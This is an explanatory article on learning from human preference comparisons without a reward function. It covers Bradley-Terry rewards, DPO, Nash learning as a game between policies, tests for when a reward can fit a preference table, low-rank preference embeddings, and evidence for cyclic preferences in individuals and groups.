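# Learning from preference comparisons without a reward function: the general preference model and Markov games

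## Background: policies, comparisons and games

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a decision-making system from comparisons instead of scores. A person picks the better of two samples of the system's behaviour, and training then shifts the system towards behaviour that wins such comparisons. Most raters find it easier to choose between two answers than to score either one. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) covers the use of this approach in robotics, recommendation and search. It is now a leading technique for fine-tuning large language models.

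Most of these methods assume that each behaviour has a hidden numerical value, its reward, and that people's choices are noisy readings of that value. The general preference model is a function that gives the probability that people prefer one behaviour to another, without assuming that rewards determine these preferences. A learner that has only this function has no reward to maximise, so learning becomes a game between two policies.

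### Decisions in sequence

Suppose a visitor tells a travel assistant that she wants to get to the harbour. The assistant can name a route at once, or first ask whether she is walking or driving. If it asks, she replies, and the assistant then names a route.

The *state* is everything the two have written by the time the assistant must reply. The *action* is the reply. The *transition* is the rule, usually random, that turns a state and an action into the next state. For example, after the question about transport, the visitor might write "walking" with probability 0.7 and "driving" with probability 0.3. A *policy*, written π, gives a probability to each possible action in each state. A *trajectory* is the record of states and actions from the first message to the last. Together, the policy and the transition rule determine the probability of each trajectory. If a policy asks the question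 half the time and always sends walkers along the river, then the trajectory "question, walking, river path" has probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the formal version of this set-up. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, which is true here because the state contains the whole conversation. In *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025) use MDPs at several scales, where an action can be one turn of a dialogue, one step in a chain of mathematical reasoning, or a single token (a word or fragment of a word). In the last two cases the transition is deterministic, because the next state is just the old text with the new piece added.

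An ordinary MDP also has a reward, a number for each state and action, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. A *reward-free MDP* has no such number. Swamy and colleagues define theirs by its states, actions, transitions and horizon H, the number of steps. These don't determine whether one trajectory is better than another, so that information has to come from people who compare trajectories.

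In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) have raters compare two complete conversations with the same starting point, rather than single turns. They argue that a rater who sees only one turn will struggle to choose between a direct answer and a request for more detail, because the value of the request depends on how the user responds and what the assistant does with the response. In the harbour case, the question about transport looks like a delay until the visitor says she is driving.

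### From comparisons to a reward to a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, begins with a language model already trained to imitate good answers. As *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes, the model then produces two replies, y₁ and y₂, to each prompt x, and a person marks the better one. These comparisons form a dataset of preferred and rejected replies.

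The next step fits a reward to these choices, and for this the developer needs a rule connecting rewards to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here ≻ means "wins against", r is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give each reply a 50% chance. A reward gap of 1 gives the better reply about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 about 88%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) presents a derivation of the formula from psychology and economics. It assumes that a person perceives each option's true reward plus an independent random error. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities take exactly this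 form.

Fitting means adjusting a neural network r until the observed choices are as probable as possible. In practice the training procedure minimises the average of

−log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

over the dataset. Only differences between rewards enter, so adding the same amount to every reply to a given prompt changes nothing. Comparisons can therefore never fix the absolute level of a Bradley-Terry reward.

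For behaviour that unfolds over many steps, the common choice is to put the sum of the rewards along each trajectory, or along a segment of it, into the logistic function. This assumes that people compare behaviour by summed reward, which could be false. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give the example of two short clips of a fast car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but has not hit it yet; in the other, it escapes the wall with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because it contains no penalty so far, yet most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people respond instead to regret, meaning how far each decision fell short of the best available one. The regret model predicted the choices they collected from people on a grid-world task better than the sum did.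 It still includes a hidden reward and changes only how that reward produces choices.

The last step trains the policy to earn a high reward without drifting far from the model it started as, the *reference policy* π_ref. The training objective is

expected r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation runs over replies drawn from π. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over replies drawn from π, of the logarithm of π's probability for the reply divided by π_ref's; it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours replies that π_ref would rarely produce. The number β sets the price of drifting. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The fitted reward is reliable only for replies like those it was fitted on, and without the penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring replies.

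This objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Take two replies that the reference policy produces equally often, with a reward gap of 1. When β is 1, the trained policy gives the better one 73% of the time. At β = 0.5 the figure is 88%, and at β = 0.1 the worse reply has practically vanished. For real language models nobody can compute Z(x), which sums over every possible reply, so developers approach the solution by reinforcement learning: the model generates replies, the reward network scores them, and the update makes high-scoring replies more likely.

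### Explicit reward, implicit reward, no reward

Writers often describe direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, as learning without a reward model. In one sense it is. DPO takes the exact solution above and turns it round, so that the reward appears in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. The developer can substitute the remaining expression into the fitting loss and train the policy directly on the winners and losers, without a separate reward network or reinforcement learning.

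DPO still has a reward, because β log (π/π_ref) plays the same role as the reward network in RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent every reward that the Bradley-Terry model allows, up to a constant for each prompt that comparisons cannot determine. DPO therefore relies on the Bradley-Terry model as much as RLHF does, and Swamy and colleagues class it with the reward-based methods.

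RLHF and DPO can still produce different policies. Zeng and colleagues give a toy example with three replies, where the reference policy produces the first two with probability one half each and never produces the third. The data contain one comparison, in which the first reply is preferred to the second. RLHF leads to a policy that produces the first reply. Any policy that gives the first reply some probability and the second none minimizes the DPO loss, even one that mostly produces the third reply, which does not appear in the data.

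The third possibility, and the subject here, is to assume no reward of either kind. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) fit a network that takes both replies as input and returns the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Training it on winners and losers works much as before, but the network never has to give a reply a value on its own. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) shows that if the two-input function splits into a score for one reply minus a score for the other, fitting it is the same as fitting a Bradley-Terry reward, as in the standard recipe.

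All three approaches can start from a reward-free MDP, since the environment supplies no scores in any of them. Knox and colleagues start from one and then learn a reward for it. The approaches differ in what the learner assumes about the people making the comparisons, not in whether the MDP is reward-free.

Without a reward function, training needs another objective. A natural substitute is the win rate, but a win rate needs an opponent. One option is to fix the opponent in advance, as identity preference optimisation (IPO) does. Each reply's chance of beating that opponent then serves as its score, which would change with a different opponent. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, a survey of this literature, that a policy trained this way has no guarantee against stronger opponents. The other option is to let the opponent adapt as well,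 which makes the problem a game.

### Constant-sum games and the minimax theorem

A two-player constant-sum game is one in which the two payoffs always add up to the same total, so whatever one player gains the other loses. A penalty kick is a convenient example. The kicker picks a side, the keeper picks a side at the same moment, and the payoff to the kicker is the probability of a goal. The keeper's payoff is the probability of no goal, and the two sum to one. With invented numbers:

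| Probability of a goal | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| **Kicker shoots left** | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| **Kicker shoots right** | 0.8 | 0.3 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the kicker always shoots left, the keeper dives left and holds the chance of a goal to 0.4. The kicker then does better by shooting right, the keeper starts diving right, and the kicker switches back to the left.

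A *mixed strategy* chooses between actions at random with set probabilities. If the kicker shoots left half the time, the chance of a goal is 0.6 whichever way the keeper dives, because it is the average of 0.4 and 0.8 for a dive to the left and of 0.9 and 0.3 for a dive to the right. If the keeper dives left 60% of the time, the chance is also 0.6 whichever way the kicker shoots. This pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*, which means that neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other's stays the same.

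The example also shows what the minimax theorem adds. Without randomising, the most the kicker can guarantee is 0.4 (by shooting left), and the least to which the keeper can hold the kicker is 0.8 (by diving left). Between these figures the outcome depends on who guesses whom. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any such game with finitely many options, mixed strategies close the gap. The best that one player can guarantee equals the best to which the other can hold them:

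max over p of min over q of V(p, q) = min over q of max over p of V(p, q)

where p and q are the players' mixed strategies and V is the first player's expected payoff. The common number, 0.6 here, is the *value* of the game. An equilibrium strategy in a constant-sum game is therefore worth having whatever the opponent does, and a player can even announce it beforehand at no cost. Games with infinitely many options do not always have a value, which is why theoretical papers add conditions. Swamy and colleagues, for instance, require the set of policies to be convex and compact (roughly, closed under mixing, bounded, and including its own edges) and use a later generalisation of the theorem.

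Munos and colleagues apply this to preferences. Each player picks a policy, and each policy produces a reply to the same prompt. The first player's payoff is the probability that a person prefers the first reply, and the second player's payoff is one minus that probability. Unlike the penalty kick, this game is symmetric, because both players choose from the same set of policies and swapping their choices swaps their payoffs. Any payoff the first player can guarantee, the second can therefore guarantee with the same strategy. By the minimax theorem, the best payoffs the two players can guarantee sum to one, so the value of the game is one half.

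With only two replies, a player has no reason to randomise. If 70% of people prefer reply A to reply B, a player who always gives A wins at least half the time against any opponent. When every reply loses more than half the time to some other reply, the equilibrium has to spread its probability over several replies, as *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. This can only happen with at least three replies and preferences that form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A language model can represent such an equilibrium without modification, since its policy is already a set of probabilities over replies.

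When a learner has a reward function, its goal is to maximize reward. Without one, the minimax theorem provides another possible goal, a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. But the theorem doesn't show whether people should want that policy, and it gives no procedure for finding one in a conversation of many turns from a limited number of human judgements. This leaves open what a system can learn from comparisons alone, and what it should aim for.

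## The general preference model and when a reward could reproduce it

In symbols, the general preference model is a function M of two trajectories. For any x and y,

M[x, y] = P(x ≻ y)

is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers x to y. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, use this definition for preferences that need not come from any reward. The rater has to pick one of the two, so

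M[x, y] + M[y, x] = 1

and the value for a trajectory against itself is one half. There are no other conditions. A learner that knows M[x, y] and M[y, z] can infer nothing about M[x, z]. Ten trajectories make 45 pairs, so M contains 45 separate numbers. A Bradley-Terry reward for the same ten has only nine, because only differences between rewards matter.

Many papers use a scale from −1 to 1. Swamy and colleagues define their preference function as 2M − 1, which turns 0.8 into 0.6 and an even split into 0. Swapping the two trajectories changes only the sign. A table with this property is called *antisymmetric* (or skew-symmetric). The two players' payoffs sum to zero instead of one, but the game is otherwise the same.

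Preferences can also be expressed as log-odds, log(M[x, y] / M[y, x]), which are antisymmetric too but have no upper or lower limit. An 80% preference means odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of 1.39. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal the reward gap r(x) − r(y), so they are the natural scale for testing whether such a reward could produce M.

### The three-route example

Suppose a navigation app guides people from a hotel to the harbour. From the start, action a leads to state u and action b leads to state v. In u the app chooses between c and d. In v there is only e. This gives three possible trajectories:

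- X: a, then c
- Y: a, then d
- Z: b, then e

People who compare complete routes prefer X to Y 80% of the time, Y to Z 70% and Z to X 60%. The full table, with the probability that people prefer the row to the column, is:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **Y** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **Z** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Each route beats one rival and loses to the other, so the preferences form a cycle. The numbers are invented, and the cycle is stronger than disagreement between people with consistent preferences could produce. Someone with a fixed ranking can agree with at most two of "X over Y", "Y over Z" and "Z over X", so in a population of such people the three percentages sum to at most 200. Here they sum to 210, so at least one person in ten would have to hold all three preferences. The general preference model allows both cycles that come from disagreement between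 consistent people and cycles that individuals hold. Whether real preferences cycle is an empirical question.

To compare two policies, run each one independently, ask which trajectory people prefer, and average over many runs:

M[π, π′] = sum over all x and y of π(x) · π′(y) · M[x, y]

where π(x) is the probability that π produces trajectory x. Take a policy that chooses a half the time and always follows it with c, so that it produces X and Z equally often. Against a rival that always takes Y, it wins 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55% of the time. Against a rival that always takes Z, it wins 45%.

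Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* that, because the win rate is an average, a reply that some people love and others hate can have the same win rate as one that nearly everyone finds acceptable. Similarly, a policy that usually wins but occasionally produces something catastrophic can have the same win rate as one that never produces anything catastrophic.

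The scale the developer averages on also matters. Averaging on the −1-to-1 scale ranks replies in the same order as averaging probabilities, but log-odds give extra weight to near-certain wins. Suppose a reply has three equally common rivals and beats them 99%, 25% and 20% of the time. Its win rate is 48%, so it loses slightly more often than it wins, yet its average log-odds are about +0.7. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a training method that maximises average log-odds, which is a different objective from the win rate.

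### What the rater compares

A developer can ask people about whole trajectories or about smaller pieces of behaviour.

| What people compare | What can affect their choice | What the rater has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Single state-action pairs | One decision and its immediate situation | Judge a move without its history or its consequences |
| Every step so far | Everything up to the current step | Give a new verdict after each step |
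| Final states | Only the outcome | Judge two outcomes once |
| Whole trajectories | The outcome and everything on the way to it | Take in two complete records, then choose once |

Comparisons of whole trajectories are the most general kind. A preference about outcomes is a trajectory preference that ignores the path. Verdicts on single state-action pairs can be summed into a verdict on a trajectory, but the sum leaves out anything that depends on how the steps combine. Swamy and colleagues test a preference that depends on how the steps combine, in which the agent should collect as much reward as possible in the first three quarters of a trajectory without letting the return in the last quarter cross a threshold.

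Comparing the partial trajectories after every step can express any preference that comparing whole trajectories can, because the last comparison covers the complete trajectory and the developer can give it all the weight. Equal weights are more restrictive. Routes X and Y both start with a, so they tie at one half after the first step. If the developer averages the results from the two steps, X can beat Y at most 75% of the time, below the 80% in the table. Comparing only final states would be even more restrictive here, because every pair ties if all three routes end at the same harbour gate.

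Some of these distinctions disappear in a conversation, because the state already contains all the text. A final state that includes the last reply is therefore the whole trajectory.

Shorter comparisons take less reading, but the rater has to guess where a step will lead, which is why Lang and colleagues objected to comparing single turns. Comparing whole trajectories removes the guesswork but makes learning harder, because one verdict has to cover many decisions. Wang and colleagues also require that raters see only trajectories the system has produced, because people may have no sensible opinion about artificial ones, such as images made of random pixels.

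### A test for a Bradley-Terry reward

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give an exact test for when a reward can reproduce a table of preferences. They state it for Elo ratings, the chess rating system, which is the Bradley-Terry model with players in place of behaviours. A Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce M if and only if, for every three behaviours x, y and z,

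log(M[x, y] / M[y, x]) + log(M[y, z] / M[z, y]) + log(M[z, x] / M[x, z]) = 0

If there is such a reward, the three terms are r(x) − r(y), r(y) − r(z) and r(z) − r(x), which sum to zero. Conversely, if the sum is zero for every triple, we can construct such a reward by choosing any behaviour z, setting its reward to 0, and giving every other behaviour a reward equal to its log-odds against z. Because the sum is zero, the log-odds of x against y then equal r(x) − r(y), as the Bradley-Terry model requires.

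The converse uses only triples that contain z, so a tester needs to check only those. For ten behaviours, that means checking 36 of the 120 triples. The number 36 is also the difference between the 45 numbers in M and the nine in a reward. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) gives the general count for m behaviours as (m − 1)(m − 2)/2.

All this assumes that people have compared every pair. *The Network HHD* (2020) gives an example with missing pairs. A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each 99% of the time, and there is no data on A against C or B against D. No reward fits these preferences, but checking triples can't show this because no triple is complete. When pairs are missing, the log-odds must sum to zero around every closed loop of any length for a reward to fit.

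In the three-route example there is one triple, and the sum is

log(0.8/0.2) + log(0.7/0.3) + log(0.6/0.4) = 1.386 + 0.847 + 0.405 ≈ 2.64

so no Bradley-Terry reward can produce these preferences. With real data the sum will almost never be exactly zero, even when a reward exists, and the tester has to allow for sampling error. If 100 people compare each pair, the standard error of this sum is about 0.39, and 2.64 is far outside it. With ten people per pair the standard error is about 1.2 and the evidence is much weaker.

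A developer can fit a reward anyway, and the procedure will run without an error. Balduzzi and colleagues show that the fitted reward makes each behaviour's predicted average win rate match its observed one. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, X wins 60% on average (80% against Y, 40% against Z), while Y and Z each win 45%. The fitted reward therefore gives Y and Z the same value and X a value about 0.41 higher. It predicts that people prefer X to Z 60% of the time, but they actually prefer Z 60% of the time.

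Balduzzi and colleagues found something very similar with three real Go programs, Zen and two versions of AlphaGo. The AlphaGo version with a value network beat the version with a policy network 70% of the time. The policy-network version always beat Zen, and Zen beat the value-network version 60% of the time. Elo ratings, fitted to these and five other programs, predicted the wrong winner in two of the three match-ups. Ratings with two extra numbers per program predicted the right winner in all three.

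### Transitive preferences can fail the test too

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time. These preferences are transitive, with A first, B second and C third, but they don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model the odds multiply, so odds of 1.5 to 1 for A over B and for B over C give 2.25 to 1 for A over C, which is about 69% instead of 60%. The log-odds around the triple sum to 0.41 instead of zero.

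This is a milder failure than a cycle. A fitted reward still puts A, B and C in the right order but gets the probabilities wrong, giving about 57% for A over B and for B over C, and 63% for A over C. A score could reproduce the preferences exactly under a different rule, such as one where the higher score wins 60% of the time however large the gap. But no rule where the higher score always wins more than half the time can reproduce the preferences among the three routes, because X would need a higher score than Y, Y than Z, and Z than X.

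So failing the log-odds test rules out a Bradley-Terry reward, but not every kind of reward. Similarly, *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) shows that every game that Elo ratings fit exactly is transitive, but some transitive games have no exact Elo ratings. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) describes real-world games as transitive but not additive, meaning that players can be ranked, but the differences in their ratings do not determine the odds. If human preferences were like that, a developer could keep a reward and change only the formula that links it to choices.

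### Between a reward and an unrestricted table

A language model can produce too many replies for anyone to specify a separate preference for every pair. A practical preference model therefore needs some structure, ideally less restrictive than a reward function and still allowing cyclic preferences.

The *rank* of the table of log-odds is one measure of its structure. It is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be built as weighted sums. Antisymmetric tables always have even rank. If a reward produces the log-odds, each row is a weighted sum of two rows, one of all ones and one of the rewards, so the table has rank 2 (or 0, if all the rewards are equal).

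It would be natural to conclude that cycles need rank 4, but they don't. The three-route table has only three rows, and any antisymmetric table of that size has rank 2 unless it is all zeros. To see what is special about rewards, give each behaviour two numbers, (x₁, x₂) for x and (y₁, y₂) for y, and let the log-odds of x against y be

x₁y₂ − x₂y₁

Every antisymmetric table of rank 2 has this form. If the second number is 1 for every behaviour, the expression becomes x₁ − y₁, an ordinary reward difference. Letting the second number vary makes cycles possible. The points X = (1, 0), Y = (0, 1.386) and Z = (−0.611, −0.405) reproduce the three-route example, up to rounding.

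Some preference patterns need a higher rank. On a plane, each behaviour beats those that lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Suppose a route W beats X, Y and Z. All three must then lie within the same half-turn anticlockwise from W. The one closest to W in that direction cannot be beaten by the other two, so the three cannot form a cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove the general result that a cycle with one option that beats all its members needs more than two numbers per behaviour. They also prove that, for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some cycle to which no such option can be added.

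Zhang and colleagues implement this algebra with a neural network. A language model takes the prompt and one reply and returns a list of 2k numbers, the reply's *embedding*. A second component takes only the prompt and sets a weight for each of the k pairs of coordinates. The log-odds between two replies are the weighted sum of x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ over those pairs, and the logistic function turns the result into a probability. Zhang and colleagues call this the General Preference embedding Model, but it is only one way to represent a general preference model. With enough coordinates, it can match any table of log-odds for a finite set of replies; they use between two and eight in their experiments. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that economic theorists had already used antisymmetric forms of this kind to extend von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, the standard theory of choice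 under risk, to preferences that cycle.

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on four artificial datasets in which every three replies form a cycle. It predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, which shows that it can represent cycles. A Bradley-Terry reward predicted between 50% and 63% correctly. No reward can exceed 67% on such data, because a ranking of three replies can agree with at most two of the three comparisons.

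On ordinary comparisons the advantage is smaller and less consistent. With a 2-billion-parameter base model, Zhang and colleagues report 82.3% for the embedding model on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, against 74.9% for Bradley-Terry. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the scores are 91.9% and 90.6%. On the newer RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues found no advantage at the larger size. Bradley-Terry scored 70.10%, while the embedding model scored 70.08% with two dimensions and 69.69% with four. Perhaps most comparisons in these benchmarks have one clearly better answer, in which case a reward is enough.

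Huang and colleagues propose a hybrid that adds a reward difference to the embedding score. The hybrid relies on the fact, also used by Balduzzi and colleagues, that every antisymmetric table splits in exactly one way into reward differences and a purely cyclic remainder. In the three-route example, the reward part gives X a reward of 0.33, Y −0.18 and Z −0.15. The cyclic part adds 0.88 to the log-odds of X over Y, of Y over Z and of Z over X. In the hybrid, a large enough reward can make one option preferred to all the others, despite any cycle.

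The hybrid scored 70.95% on RewardBench 2 with the larger model, 0.85 points above Bradley-Terry. The derivation of its split into a reward part and a cyclic part requires the embeddings to average to zero, but in one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues accept that the cyclic part may therefore contain some of the ranking, so it would be a mistake to treat the reward part as people's true underlying reward.

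For mathematical analysis it helps to fix the features in advance. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, do this with the generalised bilinear preference model:

M[x, y] = μ(φ(x)ᵀ Θ φ(y))

Here φ(x) is a known list of d features of x, and Θ is an unknown antisymmetric d × d matrix of rank at most 2r. The function μ turns scores into probabilities and satisfies μ(z) + μ(−z) = 1, as the logistic function does. The learner has to estimate only Θ. With 100 features, a reward that is a weighted sum of features has 100 unknowns. An unrestricted Θ has 4,950, but a Θ of rank 2 has 197, so a model that allows cycles can have only about twice as many unknowns as the reward.

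Earlier theoretical work mostly assumed features for each pair of items. Lee and colleagues argue that developers usually have features of single items, which their model uses directly. *GL-LowPopArt* (2025) had pointed out that the embedding model had no guarantee on its estimation error. That paper extended the low-rank version to duelling bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees which one wins.

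### Fitting the model and what it costs

Whatever the structure, the developer fits the model in the same way as a reward, by minimising the average of

−log M[winner, loser]

over the observed comparisons. If 80 of 100 people prefer X to Y, and nothing ties that entry to the others, the minimum is at M[X, Y] = 0.8. An unrestricted table would learn nothing about pairs that nobody has compared, so a developer needs a network or a low-rank structure to extend the data to new replies. Zhang and colleagues also allow the label to be a proportion, which is useful when several people judge the same pair. Some developers skip the fitting altogether: as Swamy and colleagues note, they prompt a language model to choose between two outputs and use its answers as M.

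A network that reads both replies together is flexible, but it needs a run for every pair, so comparing 100 replies with one another takes 4,950 runs. The embedding model needs 100 runs, one per reply, followed by arithmetic that takes little compute. The network that reads both replies may also give a different answer when they swap places, which the embedding model rules out by construction. Zhang and colleagues report that shuffling the order during training leaves much of this effect in place. A developer can force consistency by running both orders and averaging the results, but this doubles the number of runs.

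No version of the model scores a single output on its own. Even a version that gives each output an embedding, which is a list of numbers, needs two embeddings to predict a preference. A reinforcement learning algorithm that requires a number for each trajectory must therefore compare each trajectory with a second one.

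## Arguments for and against dropping the reward function

A developer who adopts the general preference model gives up scoring each behaviour. Researchers have given four reasons for doing this. One person's preferences may cycle. A group's preferences may cycle even if no member's do. Some goals have a best policy but can't be expressed as a reward. Even when people do choose according to a reward, their comparisons may not reveal it.

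### Cycles in one person's choices

Some people's majority choices (what they pick more than half the time) seem to form cycles, which no reward can explain, as the three-route example showed.

The best-known evidence comes from Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*. He offered Harvard students pairs of these gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
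| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the payoff as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made payoffs easier to compare than chances. Tversky expected some students to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the one with the higher payoff. The difference in chance between a and e is large, so he expected the same students to choose e over a, and their preferences would then form a cycle.

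Tversky screened 18 students and kept the eight who showed signs of intransitive preferences. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose between each pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. The first student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also e over a 85%. Six of the eight had intransitive majority choices, and the result was significant at the 5% level for five of them. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

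Tversky chose both the gambles and the students to produce cycles, so these figures show that cycles can happen but not how common they are. The spacing of the gambles also affected the results. In a separate test with 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only six did when he widened the gaps between the chances.

The main objection to dropping the reward function is that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even if the person never has a cyclic preference. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates this with an academic adviser who meets a student three times a week and always picks the meeting place closest to where she has just taught. She has a consistent ranking each day, which is A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays, and C, A, B on Fridays. Over many weeks, however, she picks A over B, B over C,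 and C over A two thirds of the time each.

A mixture of rankings can't produce every pattern, though. The three percentages around a cycle can sum to at most 200, the same limit that applies to a population of consistent people. The adviser's percentages sum to exactly 200. Regenwetter and colleagues applied this limit to Tversky's data and to data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They found violations only about as often as a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce by chance. Tversky's first student chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and e over a 85%, for a sum of 215. With 20 choices per pair, the standard error of that sum is about 17 points, so the excess could easily be chance.

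Later studies disagree with each other. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people choose by the kind of rule Tversky had in mind, where a small difference on the more important attribute counts for nothing. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, did find cycles. They designed lotteries around a known paradox, which the following three (invented) lotteries show. Each has three equally likely payoffs:

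- First: 2, 4 or 9
- Second: 1, 6 or 8
- Third: 3, 5 or 7

Three lotteries can be set up so that the first will probably pay more than the second (in five of nine cases), the second more than the third, and the third more than the first. Someone who always takes the lottery that is likelier to pay more will therefore have cyclic preferences. Butler and Pogrebna report that cycles can be the most common pattern of choice over such lotteries, even after allowing for explanations that combine transitive preferences with randomness. Psychologists still disagree about the causes. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) compares accounts in which people trade attributes off against each other with accounts in which they don't.

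I think the mixture explanation matters less for reward learning than for psychology. It means the adviser can still be considered rational, but it doesn't give a developer a reward that fits the adviser's choices, because her log-odds around the cycle sum to 2.08 instead of zero. A reward that took the day of the week as an input could explain her choices, but the developer would have to know that the day matters and record it.

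Another response is to accept that the cycles exist but treat them as mistakes that an AI system shouldn't copy. The students' confidence in their own transitivity somewhat supports this view. However, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that rationality doesn't require globally coherent preferences, although they present their arguments as brief and not decisive. The lottery example suggests that whether a cycle is a mistake depends on the case. "Take whichever is likelier to pay more" is a reasonable rule for a single choice, and it's hard to say which of the three choices is the mistake.

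### Cycles in a group

Condorcet's paradox, which dates from 1785, needs no unusual individuals. Take three raters and three replies:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1** | A | B | C |
| **Rater 2** | B | C | A |
| **Rater 3** | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. A reward function could represent each rater's ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* generalizes this example from three raters to three groups of raters. The majority preferences cycle whenever each group makes up less than half of the population.

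Developers usually pool the answers of many raters and fit one reward to them. In this example, the fitted reward is the same for all three replies if each pair is compared equally often. Otherwise, the result depends on which comparisons the developer happened to collect. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* works through the extreme case where one pair is missing. Without comparisons of A and C, the data show A beating B and B beating C, so A gets the highest reward. If the raters' preferences stay the same but the missing comparisons are those of A and B, B gets the highest reward, and if they are those of B and C, C does.

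A defender of rewards can reply that the mistake was to pool the raters. If the developer fits a separate reward for each kind of rater, the cycle disappears. The same could be true of language models that act as judges. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), a model repeatedly chooses between items from a fixed set. The pooled choices can form cycles, but the paper argues that the model may follow different coherent orderings on different occasions, and the paper recovers these orderings from the pooled choices.

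Separate rewards work well if the developer can tell which kind of person is using the system. Otherwise, one policy has to serve everyone, and the developer needs some way to combine the rewards. Simply adding them is hard to justify, because a comparison records only which reply a rater prefers, and not whether rater 1 cares more about the choice than rater 2.

How often do such cycles occur? *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) gives a theoretical answer. Suppose each rater ranks n replies in a completely random order. The probability that the majority preferences contain a cycle is then at least

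1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂n)

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches 1 as the number of replies grows. With three raters and three replies it is only 12 in 216, or about 6%. Real raters are not random, though, and tend to agree that some replies are bad. A cycle may also be harmless. If one reply beats all the others, a cycle among the losers doesn't affect which reply is best.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) measures how often cycles occur when language models are compared by benchmark metrics instead of by people. It treats metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters on which of two models is better at each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. At least one cycle appeared in 51 subjects. This was a broad search, because a subject counted if any three models formed a cycle under any three of the six metrics. The result is still relevant to human raters,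 because someone who weighs accuracy against length and clarity is in a similar position to a committee.

Neither figure measures how often people or language-model judges form cyclic preferences when comparing replies to the same prompt. That rate would be hard to estimate from ordinary datasets, because the standard method collects two replies per prompt and a cycle needs at least three. Even with three replies, noise can look like a cycle. If people are evenly split on every pair and the developer collects one answer per pair, a quarter of all triples will be cyclic by chance.

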